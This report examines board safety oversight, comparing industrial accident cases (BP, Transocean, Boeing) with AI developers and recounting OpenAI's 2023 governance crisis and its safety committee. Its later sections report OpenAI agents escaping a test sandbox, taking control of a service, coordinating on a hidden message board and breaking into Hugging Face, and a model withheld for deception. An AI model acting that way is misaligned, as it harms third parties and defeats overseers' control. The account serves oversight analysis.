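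After the Texas City explosion, the agency urged BP to commission an independent review. The result was the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its 11 members and their staff visited BP's five American refineries, surveyed workers and interviewed managers. They looked for weaknesses in how BP managed safety and left the cause of the explosion to other investigators.

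The Baker Panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks, equipment failures and excessive pressures that can lead to fires and explosions. BP had become much better at personal safety and had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that it was managing process safety. It tracked some figures relevant to process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated. The panel also thought BP's system probably led to underreporting of near misses.

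The panel thought leadership on process safety had to start with BP's board. It called on the directors to monitor process safety closely, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, and wanted an independent monitor to report to them every year for five years on whether BP was carrying out the panel's recommendations. BP said it would adopt the recommendations, Convenience Store News reported.

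None of BP's independent directors had a background in refinery operations and process safety, so in 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also asked BP to appoint one who did and put that person on the board's ethics and environment committee. BP had not done so by the time of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. It had instead hired L. Duane Wilson, a member of the Baker Panel and former refining executive, to advise the board for five years. It had also widened the committee's role in overseeing safety risks and begun sending it a quarterly set of safety figures known as the Orange Book.

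### Why a falling injury rate can mislead

The oil industry usually measures personal safety by the recordable injury rate, which is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. One hundred full-time employees work roughly that many hours in a year, so a rate of 1 means about one injury a year per 100 workers.

Suppose a company's staff work 40 million hours a year and suffer 200 injuries, nearly all of them minor. The injury rate is 1.0 per 200,000 hours worked. The next year minor injuries fall to 150, but an explosion kills 11 people and injures 17. Deaths and injuries now total 178, so the rate falls to 0.89, and the company by this measure appears safer in the year of the explosion.

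Something similar happened at Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon. Its annual report for 2010 disclosed bonuses for what it called its best ever year in safety, even though the rig's explosion that year killed 11 workers. The company later apologised. The formula for safety bonuses used injury rates, the potential severity of incidents and the number of dangerous objects crews dropped.

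The formula gives every injury the same weight, and minor injuries and major accidents also have different causes. Handrails, gloves and good habits reduce minor injuries, but they don't fix a corroded pipe or a faulty alarm. Minor injuries are common enough for managers to see a trend within months, while a company may go decades without an explosion even as its risk of one grows.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists several similar cases. Before explosions killed 23 workers at a Phillips chemical plant in 1989, the plant had gone several million working hours without an injury that made anyone miss a shift. Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before a fire killed seven people there in 2010. These cases are good evidence that a low injury rate does not rule out an accident, but they cannot show that it makes one more likely, because the list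 includes only places that had accidents.

### What BP's safety committee saw before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing work on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers and causing the United States' worst offshore environmental accident. Executives were visiting the rig that day, partly to celebrate its low injury rate.

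By then BP's board had a safety committee, a process safety adviser and a quarterly report called the Orange Book, which covered BP's exploration and production business worldwide. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the report gave no insight into the state of the safety systems and physical barriers meant to prevent a major accident, or into threats to them. It also set no targets, so directors had nothing to judge the figures against.

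BP compiled a related report on the Gulf of Mexico for regional managers. The 2009 edition recorded no deaths or major incidents. Its lines for overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risk, and follow-up to those assessments had no numbers. It did not count kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well that can lead to a blowout. Several rigs working for BP had experienced kicks.

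A director reading such figures would have thought the company was doing well. No independent member of the committee had a professional background in offshore drilling, so nobody on it was well placed to ask why the report did not mention kicks. The committee depended on BP's managers both for the numbers and for any warning that important numbers were missing. The main weakness of a board safety committee is that its members can question the indicators they receive but are likely to miss a problem that no indicator measures, unless someone raises it or they know enough to ask.

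The U.S. Chemical Safety Board does not settle whether a director with drilling experience would have made a difference. Such a director might well have noticed the gap, but management would still have had to collect the data. BP's board also had an expert adviser, and BP created the Orange Book after hiring him, yet it still had these faults.

Targets lower in the company had a similar effect. The performance contract for BP's vice president of drilling and completions included goals for containing costs but none for process safety. Those goals helped cut about 10% from his 2009 budget. Transocean required every crew member to submit a card each day describing a safe or unsafe act. Some hesitated to write critical cards because they feared reprisals, and workers reported that safety meetings focused more on the number of cards than on their content. Directors would have learned very little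 about the risk of a blowout from figures based on such cards.

Some people at the top knew the measures were poor. In September 2009 Transocean's president, Steven Newman, complained to colleagues that the company's supposed early warning indicators had "nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". Federal investigators also found that BP and Transocean had all but ignored the lessons of two near misses shortly before the explosion, the Los Angeles Times reported in *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

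Committees can also fail in simpler ways. When the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand exploded in November 2010, the board's two-member health, safety and environment committee had not met for 13 months, although it was supposed to meet at least every six. The board also did not know about an insurance survey that had warned of a methane explosion.

### How much two cases can show

The Boeing and BP cases don't show how many accidents board committees have prevented. Both companies are well documented because investigators wrote reports on their disasters, and investigators don't write reports on disasters that a committee prevented.

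It is hard to tell from one company's record, even a long one, whether its safety committee works. If a committee halved the yearly chance of a disaster from 4% to 2%, the chance of getting through five years without one would rise only from about 82% to 90%, so most companies would avoid a disaster with or without the committee. The door plug blowout is therefore weak evidence against Boeing's committee, and a decade without a disaster would have been weak evidence in its favour. Statistical comparisons are more practical in banking, where there are many more companies to compare.

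The cases are more useful for showing how information failed to reach the board. The BP case shows that a board can have a safety committee and still miss the most important risk. At Boeing, people inside the company knew about the danger, but the directors did not. This is a reasonable case for better reporting to boards, but a weaker one for safety committees themselves.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

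An AI developer can easily make the same mistake with its safety figures. It might report the share of conversations in which its model gave a harmful answer, or the number of abusive accounts it closed. Both figures could improve every quarter while the risk of a catastrophe grew, because each new model could give more help to the rare attacker who got past its safeguards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggested indicators that would have tracked the risk of a blowout better, and most have a plausible counterpart in AI.

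| Offshore drilling | Possible counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| How often kicks occur | How often testers or attackers get past a safeguard against catastrophic misuse |
| How quickly crews respond to a kick | How long staff take to notice and close the gap |
| Overdue inspections and audits | Safety tests that staff skipped or cut short before a release |
| Faults that inspections find in barriers | Periods when monitoring was off or failed to detect planted misbehaviour |

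AI company boards also face the question of who picks the indicators they see. OpenAI's leadership briefs the board's safety committee on evaluations for major releases, much as BP's managers supplied the Orange Book. A flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, just as every 737 MAX carried the same software.

The comparison is weaker on engineering knowledge, because AI has less of it to draw on. Aircraft engineers knew that a critical system should not depend on one sensor, and the FAA could estimate how often the MAX would crash. Drillers knew that kicks can lead to blowouts. AI researchers have no comparable record linking a test result to the likelihood of a catastrophe. BP's managers could have used what the industry already knew to give their board better indicators, whereas an AI developer's managers may not know which indicators to choose. Adding an expert to the board would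 also help less where experts disagree.

Regulation also differs. The FAA had to certify the MAX before airlines could fly it, and later grounded it for 20 months. American law does not require a developer to obtain a similar certificate before releasing an AI model. This difference is smaller than it may appear, because the FAA certified the MAX with the flaw in it. Six years after Deepwater Horizon, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) warned that changes to offshore regulation still did not go far enough. But an AI developer's board has even less outside help than Boeing's or BP's had.

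The first crash also gave Boeing's directors a very public warning more than four months before the second. An AI developer's board might have no earlier disaster to alert it before a model helped someone cause a catastrophe. Its directors would then have to learn from near misses, which staff would have to recognise, record and be willing to report.

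## OpenAI, November 2023: a board that could not make its decision hold

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's directors accepted their chief executive's assurances. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, concluded in November 2023 that they could not believe their chief executive, Sam Altman, and dismissed him. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

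Much of the detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, which put most of the main participants under oath. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders and its partner Microsoft (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026). A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict does not settle who was right about the firing, because the case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit.

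### The nonprofit's board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both. The nonprofit's stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

In early November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors, who held no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

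OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly do so if it finds that the chief executive is not advancing the mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed.

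### From the dismissal to the return

Sutskever had considered seeking Altman's removal for at least a year. In his sworn testimony of October 2025, *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. At the request of the three independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to them in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

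On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on Friday. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit in protest.

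Altman later testified that the directors asked him to come back the next morning. During the weekend they also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board publicly stood by its decision. Murati had moved to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. The directors explained to Murati why Altman could not be chief executive. Just afterwards, at about 2:30 on Monday morning, she texted Altman that things looked "very bad" for him, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

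By then Altman had decided to join Microsoft, which offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. More than 750 of them signed a letter to the board threatening to quit and follow him there. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, also signed.

On Tuesday 21 November Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed by text who should sit on a new board, according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged at trial that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. By evening Altman had proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president called Summers too risky, but Altman was willing to accept him. That night Altman announced that he expected to return to OpenAI.

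Altman and Taylor set out the terms in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Taylor would chair the new board, with Summers and D'Angelo as its other members, and Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. The board would commission an independent review of what had happened. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified in 2026 that he had returned on the condition that the old board leave, and that he had wanted a stable board that "would work with me".

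### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

McCauley agreed under oath that the ChatGPT launch was one of six incidents behind the firing. Three of the others concerned an internal safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Altman had told the directors that this safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which the lawyer questioning McCauley treated as misleading. He had not told them that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review. He had also said, wrongly in her view, that OpenAI's legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary.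 *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The lawyer read out each incident and McCauley confirmed it, so the lawyer chose the incidents and some of the wording.

McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed she wanted Toner to leave the board. She and Toner also said he had delayed the appointment of a director with expertise in AI safety. The board had considered four such candidates, including Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment research. Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed people from commercial startups instead. She also testified that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

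*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's first-hand testimony that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review. She also testified that she did not believe he was telling the truth. But the screenshots on this subject in Sutskever's memo had also come from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was in question, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. When the directors voted, they were therefore relying heavily on Murati's account.

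Sutskever said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. He still thought second-hand information was useful as a reason to investigate further. His memo had suggested people the board might talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had talked to them.

### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

At trial, Altman denied that the board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The Daily Journal reported that he doubted a lack of candour was the board's full reason. Quartz (2026) adds that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and complained that the directors had given little justification for it.

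Taylor and Summers hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In March 2024, the new board expressed full confidence in him and made him a director again.

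According to the summary, the decision arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Taylor also told reporters it was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's testimony that half of the incidents involved safety reviews. The two accounts are compatible if no particular model alarmed the directors but they had stopped believing what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. Toner's testimony fits this reading, since she described a pattern of behaviour rather than any single act. Even so, the word "simply" is misleading, because directors who cannot believe reports about safety reviews cannot oversee safety, whether or not the models are safe.

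Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed these incidents without the full report. The review's independence is also open to some doubt, because Altman had proposed both directors who oversaw it. McCauley testified that she had worried that Taylor might not be impartial towards Altman. Sutskever, who had voted with her, said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

### Legal authority and effective power

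The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, meaning the law treated their vote as the organisation's own act, and nobody overturned their decision. But they lacked effective power, the ability to make a decision last when the people it depends on resist. Employees, investors and Microsoft could each make the decision very hard to sustain, and together they made it nearly impossible.

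OpenAI's employees could resign, and many of them owned valuable shares. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire them, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated in a text that paying them for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Employees with shares had good reason to object to a decision that might ruin the company, and they had less reason to stay if Microsoft was willing to cover their losses.

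Money was probably not the only motive. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about his own shares and had changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. According to a trial report posted by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed the staff letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Her signature put the same pressure on the board as one motivated by money.

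OpenAI's large investors joined its senior managers in pressing for Altman's return. Holmes and Clark reported in *Microsoft Eyes Seat on OpenAI’s Revamped Board* that Microsoft would consider investing in a new venture of his if he did not return.

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, built supercomputers for it and obtained a licence to sell products based on its technology. It had no seat on the board. But a team leaving OpenAI would need jobs, computers and the right to keep using what it had built, and Microsoft could offer a good deal of all three. This made the staff's threat to leave much more credible.

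Microsoft was also protecting itself. Nadella testified that it had given up scarce computing resources and taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. He feared a mass departure to competitors. A supplier that depends this heavily on a company is unlikely to stay neutral when the board's actions threaten that company.

The directors could still have kept to their decision and let OpenAI collapse. Sutskever recalled that executives told them this would betray the mission, and that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. A charity that exists to make AI benefit humanity might do better to close than to build something dangerous. Sutskever himself could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but he was sure OpenAI was not in them.

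Closing OpenAI would also have ended the board's control of the technology while doing little to stop its development. Hundreds of employees had threatened to continue the work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders and had no charitable mission to protect.

### How much of the failure was poor preparation

The directors also weakened their own position. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, completing an inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had not expected the decision to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed" and that the board was inexperienced. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

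The choice of Murati was especially damaging. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had materially strengthened the board's own, yet after the firing Murati was "remarkably passive" and would not tell her team that she had contributed to the decision. She wanted the board to establish the decision's legitimacy before she would serve, while the directors were counting on her to establish it. The board had apparently not settled this before announcing her appointment.

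The directors also failed to persuade anyone else. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city". If they had described the safety board incidents publicly, some employees might have hesitated before signing the letter. But much of their evidence was second-hand, and a detailed accusation would have been easier to attack.

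The board had a reason for secrecy. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have found a way to stop the discussions, a full inquiry with advance notice might have ended before any vote. Boards that suspect a chief executive of misleading them often face this problem, because they usually check a story through staff who report to that person. OpenAI's directors could have reduced the risk by hiring outside investigators earlier, speaking to the witnesses named in the memo and agreeing terms with a successor who would defend the decision.

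Better preparation might well have changed the result, or at least won the directors a better settlement, but it would not have affected who owned the shares or who supplied the computers.

The episode is weaker evidence about how boards handle safety, because nobody asked the directors to stop a release and no test result had crossed a danger threshold. Its clearest effect on safety oversight was to change who did it. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggested directors came from a safety background, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He said he wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

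### Whether companies can govern themselves

Six months after they left OpenAI's board, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that private companies developing advanced AI cannot be trusted to protect the public, because they are under pressure from profit incentives. They believed OpenAI's unusually ambitious attempt at self-governance had failed, and concluded that governments must build effective regulation.

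Their successors had already taken a different view of what went wrong. Taylor maintained that the trouble was a breakdown between one board and one chief executive. If so, better governance could repair it. In March 2024 the new board adopted governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and created more board committees. It later added a safety committee. A hotline might have given the old directors more to rely on than one executive's screenshots, but none of these measures would have made it harder for the staff to leave for Microsoft.

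The board's failure shows that independent directors do not always prevail, even with a charitable mission, no shares and the right to dismiss the chief executive, but it does not show that every form of self-governance fails. The directors attempted the most drastic action a board can take, hurriedly and with little explanation. Delaying a single model would have affected employees and investors much less, and the November events did not test whether they would have accepted it.

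It is also unclear how much profit incentives contributed to the failure. Campbell signed the letter out of concern for safety, and an unexplained dismissal can cause a revolt even at an organisation where nobody owns shares. Toner and McCauley knew the events from the inside, but they were also on the losing side, and blaming incentives reflects better on them than blaming their own mistakes.

Parts of their argument apply to other boards, which may face similar pressure because frontier developers need scarce researchers, large investments and enormous amounts of computing power. In one respect OpenAI's directors were better placed than most to resist that pressure, because they had no shares to lose and at least one of them was prepared to see the company fail.

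None of this shows that regulators would do better, and they can fail too, as the FAA did when it approved the 737 MAX. But OpenAI's staff could escape the board's authority by moving to Microsoft, whereas a law covering both companies would still have applied to them there.

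## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's new directors set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the old board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. The committee can now stop OpenAI from releasing a model. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee.

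### From a mixed panel to a committee of directors

The committee began with four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, including Altman, whose decisions the committee might have to question. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards.

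Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became its chair. By November 2025 it had four members, all directors (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. The committee had become more independent, but it had lost its technical staff and relied on management's briefings.

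By February 2025 the committee could also delay a major release until OpenAI had resolved the safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). At that point the power came from OpenAI's own arrangements, which the company could presumably have changed.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's first plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. The attorney general can therefore act for people whom a dangerous model might hurt, even though they cannot bring a shareholder suit.

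In October 2025 both officials allowed a revised plan in return for commitments. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can appoint and remove its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms for the committee.

The committee remains part of the nonprofit's board. It may review safety and security practices across OpenAI in developing and deploying models. It may also require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information its directors regularly receive.

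The committee can delay a release even when the chief executive could go ahead without breaking OpenAI's rules. For example, if tests put a model's ability to help with biological weapons just below the threshold at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, the committee could still hold the model back until outside testers had tried to get it to answer requests it should refuse. This power goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which gives the committee only oversight of leadership's decisions.

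OpenAI also accepted an unusual rule for the company's own directors. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance several interests, but on safety and security issues OpenAI's directors must consider only the nonprofit's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director could not, for example, count $500 million of lost revenue as a reason to reject a two-month delay.

Commercial pressure could still influence a decision. A director might argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or leave OpenAI without the money to do safety research, and both arguments are about the mission. The rule applies to directors, but engineers and executives make most of the decisions that affect safety.

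It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by lawyers at two nonprofit groups, says OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue. The report adds that the committee is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions in this area, but that OpenAI has not published the contract.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, they mainly made those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI can no longer drop them without breaking a commitment to two state governments.

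### The delays on record

In the same interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He answered the question under oath in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back.

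This is the best evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, because a committee that won't finish its review without more data can make management run tests it would otherwise have skipped. But the public does not know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee, and management might have delayed some of these models anyway. The lack of pushback could mean executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

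OpenAI held back another model in September 2026. It confirmed on the 28th that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of a task.

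Management appears to have made the decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's own and "seemingly unilateral", and Jain, an executive, gave the reasons. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes it as the company's choice. The committee may have privately approved or requested the decision, but there is no public evidence that it did, so this should not count as a third delay by the committee. Executives may also have expected the committee to stop the release if they did not.

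Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should make it. On that view, it makes little difference whether the chief executive or the committee decided.

### What staff noticed before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models that staff were testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented the incident. The committee also had authority over development practices, including these tests, but could use it only if it knew something was wrong.

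Most of the dates below come from two accounts OpenAI published in August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. "Agents" here means copies of the models working through tasks on their own.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed or learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance apparently did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
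| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had crashed an internal service and taken administrator control of it | Staff opened a security incident and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Staff resumed the hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
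| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Login credentials that the agents had collected matched some stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI had connected the two incidents | It disclosed its role publicly |

The responders on 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages, but OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July the message board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The company's account does not explain how that knowledge was lost in about a week. Sabin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

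One reason may be that OpenAI treated the problem as a matter of computer security. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the Hugging Face intrusion mainly in those terms. A security team that finds a hole usually closes it and lets work resume. An alignment researcher might have asked why the models kept looking for holes and whether they would find another, which they did on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed.

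OpenAI concedes that weak escalation contributed to the incident. It also had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Accounts of how OpenAI discovered the cause differ in emphasis. OpenAI's first statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity, while Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI did not recognise its models' role until after Hugging Face announced the attack. The timeline supports both accounts, because an OpenAI alert on 19 July detected the agents inside the company's network. But staff needed information from Hugging Face to connect the agents to the break-in, which had begun eight days earlier.

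One warning does seem to have reached the top of the company. On 29 September the New York Times reported that, months before the incident, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The newspaper had seen the messages but did not name the employees. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, reproduces the passage in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

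If this account is right, better escalation to management would not have been enough, because the executives had already received the warning and put the schedule first. The mission-only rule would have applied to their decision only if one of them was also a director. A committee with the power to require better monitoring could have overruled them, but only if someone had told it about the exchange.

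### When the committee heard

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July is the earliest public sign that the committee knew about the problem. In it, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident.

The committee therefore knew by 21 July at the latest, one day after OpenAI linked its models to the attack. That is reasonably fast for an incident the company already recognised as a crisis. But the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the activity in May, the alert in June or the compromised service on 5 July. OpenAI's technical report says that teams handling the July response regularly reported to executive leadership and that the remediation went through the company's established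 safety governance, but it does not say when the committee first heard.

The committee may still have been informed, since boards rarely publish what they hear. But OpenAI's public rules do not appear to have required anyone to tell it, and several of the people who would have had to report the news upwards did not understand what they were seeing.

Part-time directors cannot follow every security alert, and the one on 27 June may have looked routine. The discovery on 5 July would have been a better trigger for notifying them, because models had taken control of a system they were not supposed to control. If OpenAI had required staff to tell Kolter within 24 hours of any such event, he would have heard by 6 July, a day before the tests resumed and five days before the break-in. He could have asked who was approving the restart and whether anyone could explain the models' behaviour. He might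 also have accepted a reassuring answer, as Boeing's directors did after the first 737 MAX crash.

Since the incident, OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. These rules would probably have stopped the tests in June or July. But the process OpenAI described in August mainly concerns security, safety and research staff, and it does not specify any event that must be reported to the committee.

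### A safety framework that fell behind

The committee also oversees a framework that is partly out of date. OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the published text had not changed since April 2025. The framework does not mention that OpenAI now has two boards, or that the committee can require mitigations.

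The gap was largest at the Critical level, where a model needs safeguards even during development. The framework left those safeguards for a later update, which OpenAI was supposed to make before any model reached that level, but the update was not ready when Astra did. OpenAI restricted Astra's testing environments and added monitoring, but critics objected that it was improvising measures it should have settled in advance.

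OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework and had already changed several safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also paused some of its training, which set its research back considerably. OpenAI maintains that the Preparedness Framework is still the basis for managing its most serious risks and goes beyond the separate Frontier Governance Framework.

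A committee can't check whether management followed rules that nobody has written. BP's directors had a similar problem when they received safety figures with no targets to compare them with. OpenAI's committee can still demand safeguards where the framework has no rule, but its members would have to decide for themselves whether they were adequate.

### The preparedness team and the dismissed researchers

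The committee depends on other people to find and explain the risks. In 2024 OpenAI's head of preparedness was a member. The disputed reorganisation of the preparedness team came a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The Financial Times reported that the company described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

The newspaper and OpenAI still disagree about whether the company disbanded the team. According to Constantin, neither disputes that separate senior staff within existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. OpenAI answers that the leaders of this work all report to Jain.

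Jain can combine their findings into a single account of the risks for the committee. But the committee may then depend heavily on Jain, who also helps decide whether models are ready for release, for its overall view of those risks. A separate team would give the committee a second opinion only if the team's members could speak to directors themselves.

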